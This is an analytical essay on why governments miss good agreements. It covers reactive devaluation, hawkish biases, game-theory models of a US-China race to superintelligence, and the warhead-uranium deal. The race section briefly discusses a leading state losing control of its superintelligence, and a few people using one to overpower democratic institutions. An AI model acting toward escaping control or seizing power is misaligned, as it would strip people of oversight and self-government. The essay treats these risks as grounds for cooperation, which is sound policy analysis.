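Reactive devaluation means rating a proposal lower because an adversary made it. In an early survey by Lee Ross, Constance Stillinger and colleagues, interviewers asked Americans in the street about a plan for deep cuts in both superpowers' nuclear weapons. Of those told the plan came from President Reagan, 90 per cent thought it was even-handed or favoured the United States. The figure was 80 per cent among those told it came from unnamed policy analysts, and 44 per cent among those told it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

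Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, tested this with proposals from an ongoing conflict. They showed Israeli Jews a peace plan written by the Israeli government. Those who believed it was Palestinian rated it lower than those who knew it was Israeli. In a second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs each gave a Palestinian plan lower ratings when they thought the other side had written it. Arabs and Jewish hawks also thought a proposal attributed to Israel's dovish government was relatively bad for their own people, but Jewish doves did not. Distrust of the author therefore seems to matter more than the author's nationality.

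An adversary's reaction can similarly affect how people view their own government's proposal. According to *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction*, Israeli Jews viewed a concession that Israel had offered more favorably if they read that the Palestinians had rejected it.

Some of this could be sensible, because an adversary's approval of a vague plan is a clue to what the plan would do in practice. The participants could not question whoever wrote the plan or consult a lawyer, so they had to rely on such clues more than a foreign ministry would. A government that has checked every clause has less reason to mark a plan down because of its author.

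### One side's gain as the other's loss

In *Social perception in negotiation* (1990), the psychologists Leigh Thompson and Reid Hastie report two studies of what negotiators believe about each other. Most negotiators began by expecting the other party's interests to be completely opposed to their own. Researchers call this the fixed-pie belief, because people who hold it see a negotiation as dividing something that cannot grow.

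The belief leads to two mistakes, which Thompson and Hastie found to be unrelated. Negotiators may overlook trades between issues that matter more to one side than to the other. They may also fail to notice that they want the same thing. Thompson tested for the second mistake in a simulation with eight issues, two of which involved no disagreement. According to *Mythical Fixed Pie* (2017), 39 per cent of the pairs missed the outcome that both preferred on at least one of those two. Others reached that outcome and thought they had beaten the other side.

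Norland and Sudland could make this mistake over their joint laboratory. Both might want it to test first whether AI models could help terrorists make biological weapons. If each assumes that the other wants something else, each will hide its preference or demand a concession for agreeing, and they may settle on a testing schedule that neither likes.

The mistake appears easier to correct than reactive devaluation. Thompson and Hastie found that negotiators did most of their learning in the first few minutes, and that those who learned early earned more. But governments can learn this way only if they start talking and let their negotiators explore. Deep involvement may also make learning harder. In the experiments in *They saw a negotiation*, neutral observers were more likely than the negotiators to spot compatible interests, and high involvement made partisan observers less accurate.

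A government may also want to do better than its rival, which political scientists call a concern for relative gains. *Relative gains in the shadow of a trade war* (2022) cites US senators of both parties who have stressed winning, or at least not losing, against China in trade. A government with this concern could understand that a deal would benefit both countries and still refuse it because its rival would benefit more. This would be a real conflict of interest, unlike the fixed-pie belief, which is a mistake about what the other side wants and should change with better information. Such conflicts may be common in AI if governments see its development as a race.

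### Biases that favour hawkish advice

Kahneman and Renshon imagine a leader advised by a hawk and a dove. They list seven known biases and argue that nearly all of them would make the hawk more persuasive than the evidence warrants. The biases include reactive devaluation and the habit of blaming a rival's character.

Loss aversion may also make two countries both feel cheated when each gives up a tenth of its weapons, because each notices its own loss more than the other's. In a classroom experiment, people who had just received a coffee mug valued it at an average of $7.12, while people choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.50. The effect is weak for things that people hold in order to trade, so it should matter less for weapons that a government built as bargaining chips.

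Pseudo-certainty is the bias most directly relevant to rivalry. It means treating something as certain when it is certain only if something else happens first. In one problem, participants considered a game with a 75 per cent chance of ending at once with nothing. If it continued, they could have either a sure $30 or an 80 per cent chance of $45, and they had to choose before it began. Of the participants, 74 per cent chose the sure $30. Over both stages, the choice was between a 25 per cent chance of $30 and a 20 per cent chance of $45. When the experimenters put it that way, only 42 per cent chose the $30.

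Kahneman and Renshon apply this to Israel's debate in the 1970s about returning the Sinai Peninsula to Egypt. Hawks stressed that the territory was sure to help Israel if war came, but this argument leaves out how returning it would affect the chance of war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping the Sinai meant a 40 per cent chance of war and a 10 per cent chance of losing that war, while returning it meant a 10 per cent chance of war and a 20 per cent chance of losing. Returning it would then halve Israel's overall risk of defeat, from 4 per cent to 2 per cent. Israel did return the Sinai, and Kahneman and Renshon think the decades of peace that followed strongly suggest the hawks were wrong. But we cannot infer from the good outcome how large the risk looked beforehand, and they warn elsewhere in the chapter about judging past decisions with hindsight.

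They make modest claims for the list. The experiments did not generally involve international conflict. They found no deep reason for the hawkish pattern, and they say that nobody can prove that a bias caused a particular decision. Some of the biases can also work the other way, since an over-optimistic leader may expect too much from negotiations. Historians can look for these biases, but the list cannot be used to measure how much more suspicious governments are than they should be.

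### How organisations preserve the belief

A general staff has to prepare for war, so its threat assessments concentrate on what a rival could do at its worst. These assessments are suited to planning a defence, but not to judging whether the rival would keep an agreement. A cabinet that has no other assessment may use them for both. This is much the same mistake as pseudo-certainty, but it can happen when every office does its job and no individual is biased.

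Careers can also depend on the rivalry. *Knowledge Communities in US Foreign Policy Making* (McCourt, 2022) traces the end of the US policy of engagement with China partly to a struggle for professional status among American China experts. Those who had favoured engagement lost influence to people they had kept at the margins.

*Under Pressure* (Cerny and Truex, 2024) examines career pressure through a survey of 495 people connected with American think tanks and research organisations and interviews with 55 members of the foreign policy community. About 22 per cent of those surveyed said that they or their colleagues had felt social pressure to express certain views on China policy, and 71 per cent said they had not. The pressure was usually to sound more hawkish. Interviewees avoided the label "dovish" because in Washington it suggests naivety. Many also said they used the language of threat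 to make their ideas more persuasive, and one called the result "hawkflation".

The survey included an experiment in which half the respondents had to give their names at the start. Cerny and Truex had predicted that this would make people sound more hawkish, but it did so only among those who reported pressure, not overall. This is weak support, because only 108 people reported pressure, and the survey asked about it at the end, after half the sample had given their names. The response rate was 6 per cent, and few respondents worked for the government at the time.

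Cerny and Truex found that views on how to compete with China varied widely, including within each party. The title of Lin and Ralston (2026), *The Elusive Consensus*, makes a similar point. The pressure to sound hawkish may affect what people say more than what they think, but ministers can judge only by what people say.

The penalties for being wrong also differ. Sudland's threshold for accepting the package was a 30 per cent chance of cheating, because it would lose 28 by trusting wrongly and 12 by distrusting wrongly, and 12/(12 + 28) is 30 per cent. Suppose that trusting wrongly would do ten times as much damage to an analyst's career as distrusting wrongly. She would then protect herself by advising against any agreement with more than a one in eleven (about 9 per cent) chance of cheating. If the chance were 20 per cent, accepting the package would be better for Sudland, but advising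 against it would be safer for her.

Penalties like these are likely because wrongly trusting a rival is easier to detect than wrongly distrusting one. If Sudland signs an agreement and Norland cheats, everyone can see who vouched for Norland. But if Sudland refuses to sign, nobody learns whether Norland would have kept its word, so the next analyst starts from the same assumption with no new evidence against it.

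Making decisions in groups may do little to reduce bias against a rival. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer et al., 2022) reports three large experiments on several biases, including reactive devaluation, the tendency to value a proposal less because a rival made it. Groups were as biased as individuals, whether or not they had a leader, and diverse groups were about as biased as groups of similar people.

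### Do officials reason like the public?

Many of these experiments used students or members of the public, and professionals might do better. Joshua Kertzer tested this by collecting studies that ran the same experiment on ordinary people and on political elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) summarises and checks his results. After a correction for the number of tests, the two groups responded differently in only 19 of 162 comparisons, or 12 per cent.

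Kertzer also compared how elites and the public answered survey questions about foreign policy from 1975 to 2018. The correlation between the two groups' opinions ranged from 0.38 to 0.80 in different years. It rose to between 0.76 and 0.90 once he allowed for demographic differences, so much of the gap came from the elites' demographics rather than their knowledge.

When Guntermann and Lenz removed unsuitable comparisons and combined similar ones, the share of experimental comparisons in which elites and the public differed rose to 23 per cent. Their more serious objection is that few treatments had a significant effect, only 28 on the public and 30 on elites. Two groups that ignore a treatment will look alike, even if they would have responded differently had they paid attention. The two groups differed in 63 per cent of cases where the treatment did affect elites, but there were too few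 such treatments to support a firm conclusion.

The results are more reassuring for research on biases. Guntermann and Lenz's counts imply that, before the correction, elites and the public differed on 5 of 24 treatments involving well-known biases, compared with 27 of the other 66. Expertise probably does not make officials immune to the biases described here. But none of these experiments gave the elites a staff, several weeks and a real agreement to consider, so it would be a mistake to assume that a cabinet behaves like officials filling in a questionnaire.

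### When suspicion is correct

Distrust of a rival is sometimes right. Kahneman and Renshon cite politicians in the 1930s who excused Hitler's actions as a reaction to Germany's treatment after the First World War, when they should have blamed his character. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis criticised writers who explained the Cold War as a spiral. These writers assumed that the Soviet Union acted aggressively only because it feared the West, offered little evidence for this, and ignored cases where the use of power had worked. Looking back in *Psychology and Security*, Jervis suggests that perhaps neither more hostility nor more conciliation would have ended the Cold War sooner, so the advocates of each may have overrated their policies.

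A government can also be right to refuse an agreement that its rival would probably keep. If Norland could use the laboratory to cripple Sudland's defences, so that Sudland would lose 228 instead of 28 by trusting wrongly, Sudland should refuse unless the chance of cheating is below 5 per cent. Officials who then demand very strong evidence are weighing the stakes properly. We can call them biased only if they get the probability wrong or apply a standard that the stakes do not justify.

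It is difficult to establish afterwards whether an official who assumed hostility was biased or merely cautious. Levy (1983), in *Misperception and the Causes of War*, pays particular attention to the problems of identifying misperceptions and judging whether they made a difference. A cautious official and a biased one may write the same memo, but they should respond differently to evidence. An aggressor can easily send a friendly delegation, but will be reluctant to give up weapons it plans to use. A cautious official should therefore dismiss the delegation and take the loss of weapons seriously, while a biased one will find a reason to dismiss both. It helps if officials wrote down beforehand what would change their minds. If they named a troop withdrawal and then called it a sign of weakness when it happened, that is good evidence of bias.

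Records of past forecasts would be better still. Suppose analysts had given each of 40 promises by a rival a 35 per cent chance of being broken. If the rival broke about 14, the analysts' suspicion was justified. If it broke only two, they were too suspicious, and their next estimate of 35 per cent should carry less weight. This comparison works only for promises that the government accepted and could check, so a government that refuses nearly every agreement will have little evidence for judging its analysts.

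## The assumption that AI development is a race

Officials can misjudge the strategic situation as well as their rival. In the United States, many politicians and company leaders describe AI development as a race with China. The goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most mental work at least as well as people, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would far outperform them. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended trying to reach AGI first through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

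Calling this a race involves four claims:

- The United States and China are heading for the same finish line.
- Whoever arrives first gains a lasting advantage.
- If one side holds back, that only helps the other.
- No agreement can change this.

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. For example, China might want ASI as much as the United States does, but be able to copy a US system within months. The assumption is an institutional barrier if officials turn down a good agreement because of a false claim they never checked.

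### Two games

Suppose two states each decide whether to race or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows one state's payoffs.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| This state races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| This state holds back alone | 1 | 1 |

The games differ only in which of the top two outcomes is better. Let *p* be the chance that the other state holds back. In the prisoner's dilemma, holding back is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, and racing is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 2*p*. Racing is always better by 1, so a state should race even if it trusts its rival completely. When both states race, each gets 2, though each would have gotten 3 if both had held back.

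In the trust dilemma, if the other state holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better when *p* is above one half. If both states hold back, neither gains by switching alone. The same is true if both race, so they can get stuck in a race that neither wants.

Both games have a bargaining range, because both states prefer joint restraint to a joint race. In the trust dilemma, good evidence that the other side is holding back is enough to sustain an agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agreement also needs a penalty for cheating. If sanctions took 2 off the payoff for racing alone, racing would be worth 2 whatever the other state did, and holding back would be better whenever *p*, the chance that the other state holds back, was above one half. So an agreement might still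 work even if AI development is a prisoner's dilemma.

Playing the game repeatedly can also help. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) gives a condition under which the threat of ending cooperation keeps everyone cooperating. With the payoffs above, a state that cheats gains 1 once and then loses 1 in every later round if its rival responds by racing permanently. Cheating therefore brings no net gain on average if there is always at least an even chance of another round. But this threat doesn't deter a state that expects to win outright before the next round.

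Governments may also see no benefit in agreeing to restrain AI development. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which each player gets 2 per round if both develop AI unsafely and 1 if both develop it safely. Game theorists call this Deadlock, and players in it have no reason to want joint restraint. This changes once the risk of disaster, which builds up over the whole race, is taken into account. Two players who always choose safety get 59 each in total, while two who never do get 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, so joint safety is better if the risk of disaster is above 9/68, or about 13 per cent. A government that thinks the risk is much smaller than that may not want an agreement.

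### Is it better to race alone or to hold back together?

A popular argument for racing is that if we don't build ASI, somebody worse will. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, disputes this argument and points out that it assumes a prisoner's dilemma. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum also frame the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma before rejecting it.

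In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and going faster with less attention to risk. The model assumes that exactly one country will get there first and that both have the same beliefs about the benefits and risks. If being first is worth more than the perceived risks of going faster, both are likely to speed up, even when both would do better by slowing down together. If the perceived risks are greater, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable.

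In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to ASI is a trust dilemma. They identify two beliefs someone must hold for such a race to make sense. The first is that ASI would give its owner a decisive military advantage, through a sudden leap that others cannot match and that is large enough to overcome their nuclear deterrents. The second is that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with their own survival. Katzke and Futerman don't defend these beliefs, but argue that anyone who holds them should be afraid of the race.

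A race to build artificial superintelligence (ASI) could lead to war. A nuclear-armed rival that expects to lose its deterrent might attack data centres or chip factories before the leading country finishes its ASI project. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of this. The rival might not understand what ASI would do, but then it would not be racing. The leader might keep its project secret, but a project of that size would be very hard to hide. Or the rival might expect to win, but then the race is close and the leader has no time to spare for safety.

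If the leading country avoids war, it may still lose control of the AI it builds. An advantage over every other army probably requires AI to improve extremely fast, which leaves little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even if the country keeps control, the few people in charge of the ASI could overpower its institutions, so an American victory intended to protect democracy might end it in the United States.

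Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would rather have nobody build ASI than build it alone. They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a joint race and 0 for restraint alone (their table matches their text only if the second player's payoff is read first). If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, then holding back is better when 10*p* is more than 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which means when *p* is more than one in nine. They infer that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough. An ASI project would also need enormous data centres that satellites could see, although they note that more efficient or more scattered training would be harder to detect.

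The figure of one in nine depends on invented payoffs, and another example in the same paper implies a much higher one. The United States is about to develop ASI and thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build ASI instead, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore goes ahead, and would stop only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would not build ASI. The danger of war would lower this threshold, but by an unknown amount. Two states in a trust dilemma may still need very good verification before either will hold back.

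The two sides of this debate disagree about whether a state would still want to race if it could count on its rival to hold back. It would if the prize for being first were larger than the dangers that racing would create for that state. Abraham and colleagues leave open how large the prize and the dangers are, while Katzke and Futerman argue that a prize big enough to justify racing comes with an even bigger danger. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that adding risks such as misuse and loss of control to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

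### How bad would a disaster have to be?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) calculates how bad losing control would have to be for a moratorium on ASI to be in a state's own interest. In its model, two states each choose to race or pause. Winning safely is worth 1. If either state loses control, this reduces both states' payoffs by *C*. The winner has a 15 per cent chance of losing control if it raced, a figure based on surveys of experts, and no chance if it paused.

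In a race between two equally matched states where the loser gets nothing, each has an even chance of winning if both pause, which is worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to 82 per cent, and racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), where *C* is how bad a disaster is relative to how good a win is. Racing is better than pausing when *C* is 1, because it is worth 0.57, but worse when *C* is 2, because it is worth only 0.45.

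The formulas in the paper give these results for equally matched states:

| Type of race | Race whatever the rival does | Do what the rival does | Pause whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loser gets nothing, speed matters a lot | *C* below 1.6 | *C* from 1.6 to 8.9 | *C* above 8.9 |
| Loser gets nothing, speed matters less | *C* below 0.8 | *C* from 0.8 to 2.2 | *C* above 2.2 |
| Loser gets 30 per cent of the prize, speed matters a lot | *C* below 0.8 | *C* from 0.8 to 5.9 | *C* above 5.9 |

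The middle column shows the trust dilemma. Another possibility, if one state is well ahead, is that the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, and its rival races because that is its only chance of catching up.

Roussel and colleagues say there currently seems to be little room for a moratorium, but they think there will be more as people take the danger more seriously. They cite opinion polls, a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, a declaration by 28 countries at that year's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and the government safety institutes that followed. They also cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in 2025. These examples are better evidence of growing concern among researchers and the public than among the governments that would have to agree to a moratorium.

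The model also makes pausing look easier than it would be. In the model, one side always ends up with ASI, and there is no risk in this if both sides pause. The "pause" is therefore closer to careful development than to a ban. If careful development still carried some risk, states would have less to gain by pausing. Two of the paper's seven authors list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which published a call for a ban on superintelligence in 2025. That doesn't affect the equations, but readers may want to consider it when reading the more hopeful conclusions.

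### Would the leader stay ahead?

All these models depend on what the winner gets. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes the reasoning of people who expect the first state with ASI to dominate the rest. In their view, AI systems will at some point do most AI research themselves. Progress will then speed up, and because better systems do better research, even a small lead will keep growing. The leader will use its AI to design new weapons and defences until it can disarm its rivals with little loss to itself. They also assume that the leader can control its ASI.

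In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the law professor Gilad Abiri argues that leads in AI disappear quickly. On a website where users compare chatbots' answers, the best American model was 9.3 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in January 2024 and 1.7 per cent ahead in February 2025. The lead shrank even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China, and its companies attracted $109 billion of private investment in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China. Abiri's explanations include falling costs, published models, and researchers who take their knowledge to new employers. A Lowy Institute article from January 2026 similarly predicts that if American laboratories achieve superintelligence, Chinese ones will follow closely, as the Soviet Union followed the United States in building the atomic bomb.

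This is good evidence about AI as it existed in early 2025, but weaker evidence about a future in which AI does most AI research, because people who expect a lasting lead think the pattern will change then. Amadori and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher and leading critic of the race narrative, who accepts that such a change is plausible.

If leads are short, states have less to gain by racing, but part of the case against racing also weakens. Katzke and Futerman's arguments about war and loss of control assume a decisive advantage, and rivals have less reason to attack a project that will put them only six months behind.

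### Does holding back only help the rival?

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should build a healthy lead, partly so that it could slow down for safety work during the most dangerous period. On this view, if the United States gave up its lead early, nobody would have time to be careful.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that Aschenbrenner assumes China would let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a war to prevent it, and would then either accept American terms or be disarmed without unacceptable losses to the United States. He also assumes that the American government would care enough about safety to use its lead to improve it, but Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration cares that much.

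They also argue that some forms of restraint help both sides. No state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so a government that does safety research has good reason to give away the results. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But sharing safety methods is a much smaller sacrifice for a country than slowing down its best laboratories, and someone who accepts sharing may still believe that a pause by one side would mainly benefit the other.

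### Is China racing to superintelligence?

In a manuscript dated May 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of China racing to reach superintelligence and dominate the world "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Ó hÉigeartaigh's article *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, written after Trump returned to office, contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

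Rendall and colleagues reached a similar but more cautious conclusion in October 2026. They wrote that China does not "yet" appear bent on racing to superintelligence and, at least in public, isn't obviously talking or behaving as if it were. They saw less secrecy and less control of technology than in the nuclear arms race. They also doubted that Washington was consistently racing, since it had repeatedly loosened limits on advanced chip sales to China.

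Chinese leaders do talk about competition in AI. Abiri quotes a 2018 speech in which Xi told officials to occupy the high ground in core AI technologies. In April 2025 Xi called AI a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software, though he also warned of unprecedented risks. Two months earlier, the computer scientist Wen Gao had written in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, that AI was a "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers". None of these statements mentions superintelligence. They are evidence that China wants to be a leader in AI and to depend less on foreign technology, but it could want both without believing that AI development has an endpoint at which one country wins.

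The best evidence for a Chinese race to superintelligence comes from a company, Alibaba. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes a moratorium, cites a roadmap to superintelligence announced by Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, with more than $53 billion of investment. A company's goals are not a government's, but companies are also doing most of the racing on the American side, so anyone who treats OpenAI's goals as evidence of an American race should give Alibaba's some weight too.

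Some analysts do see a race between the US and China. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers commissioned with RAND, was introduced that September with the prediction that the race would probably intensify as the countries' wider rivalry continued. This forecast about both countries could come true even if Ó hÉigeartaigh was right about China in May 2025.

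The sceptics' case rests on fewer independent judgements than it may seem to. Rendall and colleagues rely partly on Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Dung is an author of three of the papers discussed here. But the public evidence up to October 2026 supports the sceptics' narrow claim that the Chinese state is not racing to superintelligence. If Katzke and Futerman are right that nobody could hide a superintelligence project, the lack of a visible one is further evidence for this. China could still decide to race later, and data centres that companies built for ordinary commercial AI would give it a head start.

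### How the story could come true

A false belief in a race can start one. Suppose two states are in the trust dilemma described earlier, and each thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the other will hold back. The expected payoff is 3.1 for holding back and 2.7 for racing, so both hold back. Then politicians in one state start promising to win the race, officials in the other hear them, and each side's estimate falls to 40 per cent. The expected payoff is now 2.2 for holding back and 2.4 for racing, so both race. The payoff for each outcome has not changed, but an observer who sees both states racing may well conclude that they were always in a prisoner's dilemma.

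Rendall and colleagues think China may feel that it has to race if the American narrative of a race takes hold. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing itself also makes opponents more likely to race. Officials who already assume that a rival is hostile will be easier to persuade that they have to race.

Some people benefit from the idea that AI development is a race, whether or not it is true. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that American AI companies use the idea to ask for more energy infrastructure, an end to state regulation and access to copyrighted data. Abiri found similar arguments in what companies told the US government in March 2025. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and said that state laws could harm national security. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models.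 Anthropic asked the government to remove regulatory barriers to rapid deployment. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in 2026, describes how technology companies promoted the idea in advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. It draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others.

Rendall and colleagues compare this lobbying with earlier exaggerations of foreign threats by groups that had inside information and something to gain. But a company that profits from a warning may also believe it, and the warning may be correct. The companies' interests are a reason to check their claims about China against other evidence.

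### Does talk of a race cause deregulation?

This story leads to a policy that Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". It rests on the view that extra speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight, so governments should win first and regulate later. He argues that this view has weakened regulation in the United States, and to a lesser extent in China, and has kept international agreements vague.

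His best evidence is that American officials cite the race as their reason for opposing regulation. When Trump revoked Biden's order, the White House said the order's requirements were onerous and threatened American technological leadership. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to innovate faster, without burdening developers with European-style rules. But politicians who dislike regulation for other reasons would also use whichever argument worked best, so we can't infer from their statements what they would have done without a Chinese rival.

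Some of Abiri's own examples suggest that talk of a race is not enough to produce deregulation. Biden insisted that America, not China, must lead in AI, yet his executive order required developers to share safety test results with the government. In 2025, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws argued that the United States would otherwise lose to China, but the ban did not become law. OpenAI and Anthropic warned about China but also asked the government to get better at testing powerful AI systems, which would mean more oversight.

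The evidence on China is weaker still, and Abiri says in a footnote that it is more circumstantial because Beijing's internal debates are not public. China's final rules for generative AI, issued in 2023, dropped a licence requirement from the draft. Abiri treats this as a sign of the same competitive pressure. But the rules kept security assessments, algorithm registration and strict content controls, and a government might drop a licensing scheme simply because it would be hard to run.

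Abiri notes that the only firm commitment in the Bletchley Declaration was to meet again, and he blames rivalry between the great powers. Roussel and colleagues cite the same declaration as a sign that governments are taking the danger from AI more seriously. Both could be right, but 28 countries unsure what to do about a new technology might have signed something just as vague without any race.

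Abiri shows that race rhetoric and policy often coincide and that officials use the race to justify decisions, but not how much the idea of a race affects what they decide. His main argument is that deregulation would not make a country safer even if the race is real, which doesn't depend on whether the rhetoric changes policy. To show that the race assumption blocked an agreement, we would need evidence such as records showing that officials supported a limit on AI until somebody said China would not keep to it, and that nobody checked this claim.

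## The failure to imagine unfamiliar arrangements

Routines and assumptions affect proposals that someone has already made. Sometimes a good agreement fails earlier, because no decision-maker ever considers it.

The phrase "failure of imagination" became common in policy after the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report listed imagination among the US government's main failures. Before the 2001 attacks, some officials had thought that terrorists might use an airliner as a weapon. But the CIA's counterterrorism centre had not analysed how such an attack might work, so the idea had little effect on what the government did.

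The Commission was concerned with an overlooked threat, but here the concern is an overlooked form of cooperation. Two governments that overlook a possible agreement may never learn that they missed it, because no event exposes the mistake as an attack would. It is also harder to show that an agreement was possible, because it would have had to suit the other side as well as work, while an attacker's plan only has to work.

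### What counts as a failure of imagination

A failure of imagination occurs when decision-makers never consider a feasible option. But the package that would have suited both Norland and Sudland, which included a joint laboratory and a computing quota, could fail in Norland for several other reasons that look similar to outsiders.

| What happens in Norland | Type of failure | What might help |
|---|---|---|
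| Nobody puts the package to the cabinet or its advisers | Failure of imagination | New ideas |
| The cabinet considers the package but wrongly thinks Sudland has no scientists who could work in the laboratory | Ignorance of a fact | Better information |
| The cabinet studies the package and prefers no agreement | Considered rejection | Better terms, if there are any |
| The foreign minister thinks of the package but keeps quiet for fear of looking weak | Known but politically unsayable | A private way to raise it |

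Officials can also fail to imagine an arrangement because they don't know a relevant fact. If Norland's officials don't know that they can measure how much computing Sudland uses, they are unlikely to think of a quota. If they know this and know that Sudland wants computing time, but never connect the two, more information won't help.

It is hard to tell whether advisers never thought of an option or felt unable to propose it. Ten advisers might each think of the package but stay silent because they assume the others would laugh at it. The minutes would look the same as if nobody had thought of it, so a historian would need diaries or interviews to find out.

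Considering an option also takes more than hearing about it. As a reasonable minimum, someone in the government should have worked out roughly what it would require and what it would be worth to each side. A minister who dismisses a package after a one-line summary has not usefully considered it.

### Fuel from warheads

In 1991 the Soviet Union was collapsing, with tens of thousands of nuclear weapons on its territory. Moscow planned to store thousands of them in bunkers that experts considered decrepit, with poorly paid guards. Thieves might take the uranium, or unpaid scientists might sell their skills. According to The New York Times' *From Warheads to Cheap Energy* (2014), many officials and scientists were worried, but few knew what to do.

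Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested that the United States buy the uranium. About 90 per cent of the uranium in warheads is uranium-235, the form that most readily sustains a chain reaction, compared with 4 to 5 per cent in reactor fuel. Russia could therefore dilute its warhead uranium and sell it to American power companies. Neff explained in *Liquidating the Cold War* (1997) that a kilogram of warhead uranium was worth about $24,000 as fuel, roughly twice the value of gold. The deal that followed covered an average of 25 kilograms per warhead, worth about $600,000.

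Russia would get money it badly needed, and Neff wanted much of it to go to the secret cities that had built the weapons. Their scientists would then have paid work and a good reason to guard the uranium. The United States would get fuel, and there would be less uranium for anyone to steal. The enterprises that processed the uranium would earn money from each warhead, so they would want more to destroy, whereas under an ordinary treaty Russia would have destroyed warheads because it had promised to.

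Neff called the first American responses "largely bureaucratic". Somewhat frustrated, he sent the idea to the *New York Times*, which published it on 24 October 1991. A few days earlier, he had approached Viktor Mikhailov, who ran the Soviet weapons programme, during a smoking break at a Washington meeting of American and Soviet weapons specialists. Neff later said that Mikhailov saw the benefits instantly, according to Tuhus-Dubrow's *The Little-Known Nuclear Deal That Could Help Our Climate Crisis*. Other Russians were less keen, and argued emotionally about whether to sell the products of their life's work.

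In Washington, State Department officials circulated the article and agencies commissioned studies. Two senators introduced a bill to buy the uranium, but it did not pass. Neff thought Moscow could now move faster, because the Soviet collapse had ended its own clearance process and a minister could act alone. In June 1992 he wrote to Mikhailov, by then the minister in charge, that a Russian initiative would push the Americans to decide.

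That summer the State and Energy departments drafted a proposal to buy 500 tonnes, according to *Energy from Bombs* (Timbie 2004), a history by a State Department official. Negotiators initialled a text in August, and the two governments signed it in February 1993.

The agreement was six pages long, but the commercial contract for carrying it out was nearly an inch thick. Governments and companies spent years dealing with objections and demands:

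| Who | Objection or demand | Response |
|---|---|---|
| American uranium producers and enrichment workers | Cheap Soviet uranium was hurting them. Their complaint led the Commerce Department to require a deposit of 116 per cent of the value of imports | A 1992 agreement exempted the enrichment work in warhead fuel, but kept out Russian natural uranium while prices were low |
| Ukraine | Compensation for the uranium in warheads on its territory | The United States advanced Russia $160 million to supply Ukraine with reactor fuel |
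| The US government | Evidence that the fuel came from weapons uranium | American monitors and instruments went into Russian plants, and Russians could visit American ones |
| USEC, the American company that bought the fuel | Compensation when market prices fell below what it was paying Russia | The government interviewed possible replacements, and USEC dropped the request |

The biggest problem was how to pay Russia for all of the fuel. American power companies normally bought natural uranium from a mining company and paid USEC to enrich it. The Russian fuel arrived already enriched, so the natural uranium piled up at USEC. USEC paid Russia for the enrichment, which was about two-thirds of the fuel's value. It owed the other third only when it used or sold the natural uranium, but USEC had no use for the uranium and trade restrictions prevented its sale.

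A 1996 law gave Russia ownership of this uranium and a growing quota for selling it in the United States. Two attempts to find commercial buyers then failed, and by the end of 1998 Russian deliveries were 9 tonnes behind schedule. The governments and five companies reached a settlement in March 1999. Congress helped by providing $325 million to buy the uranium from two years of deliveries.

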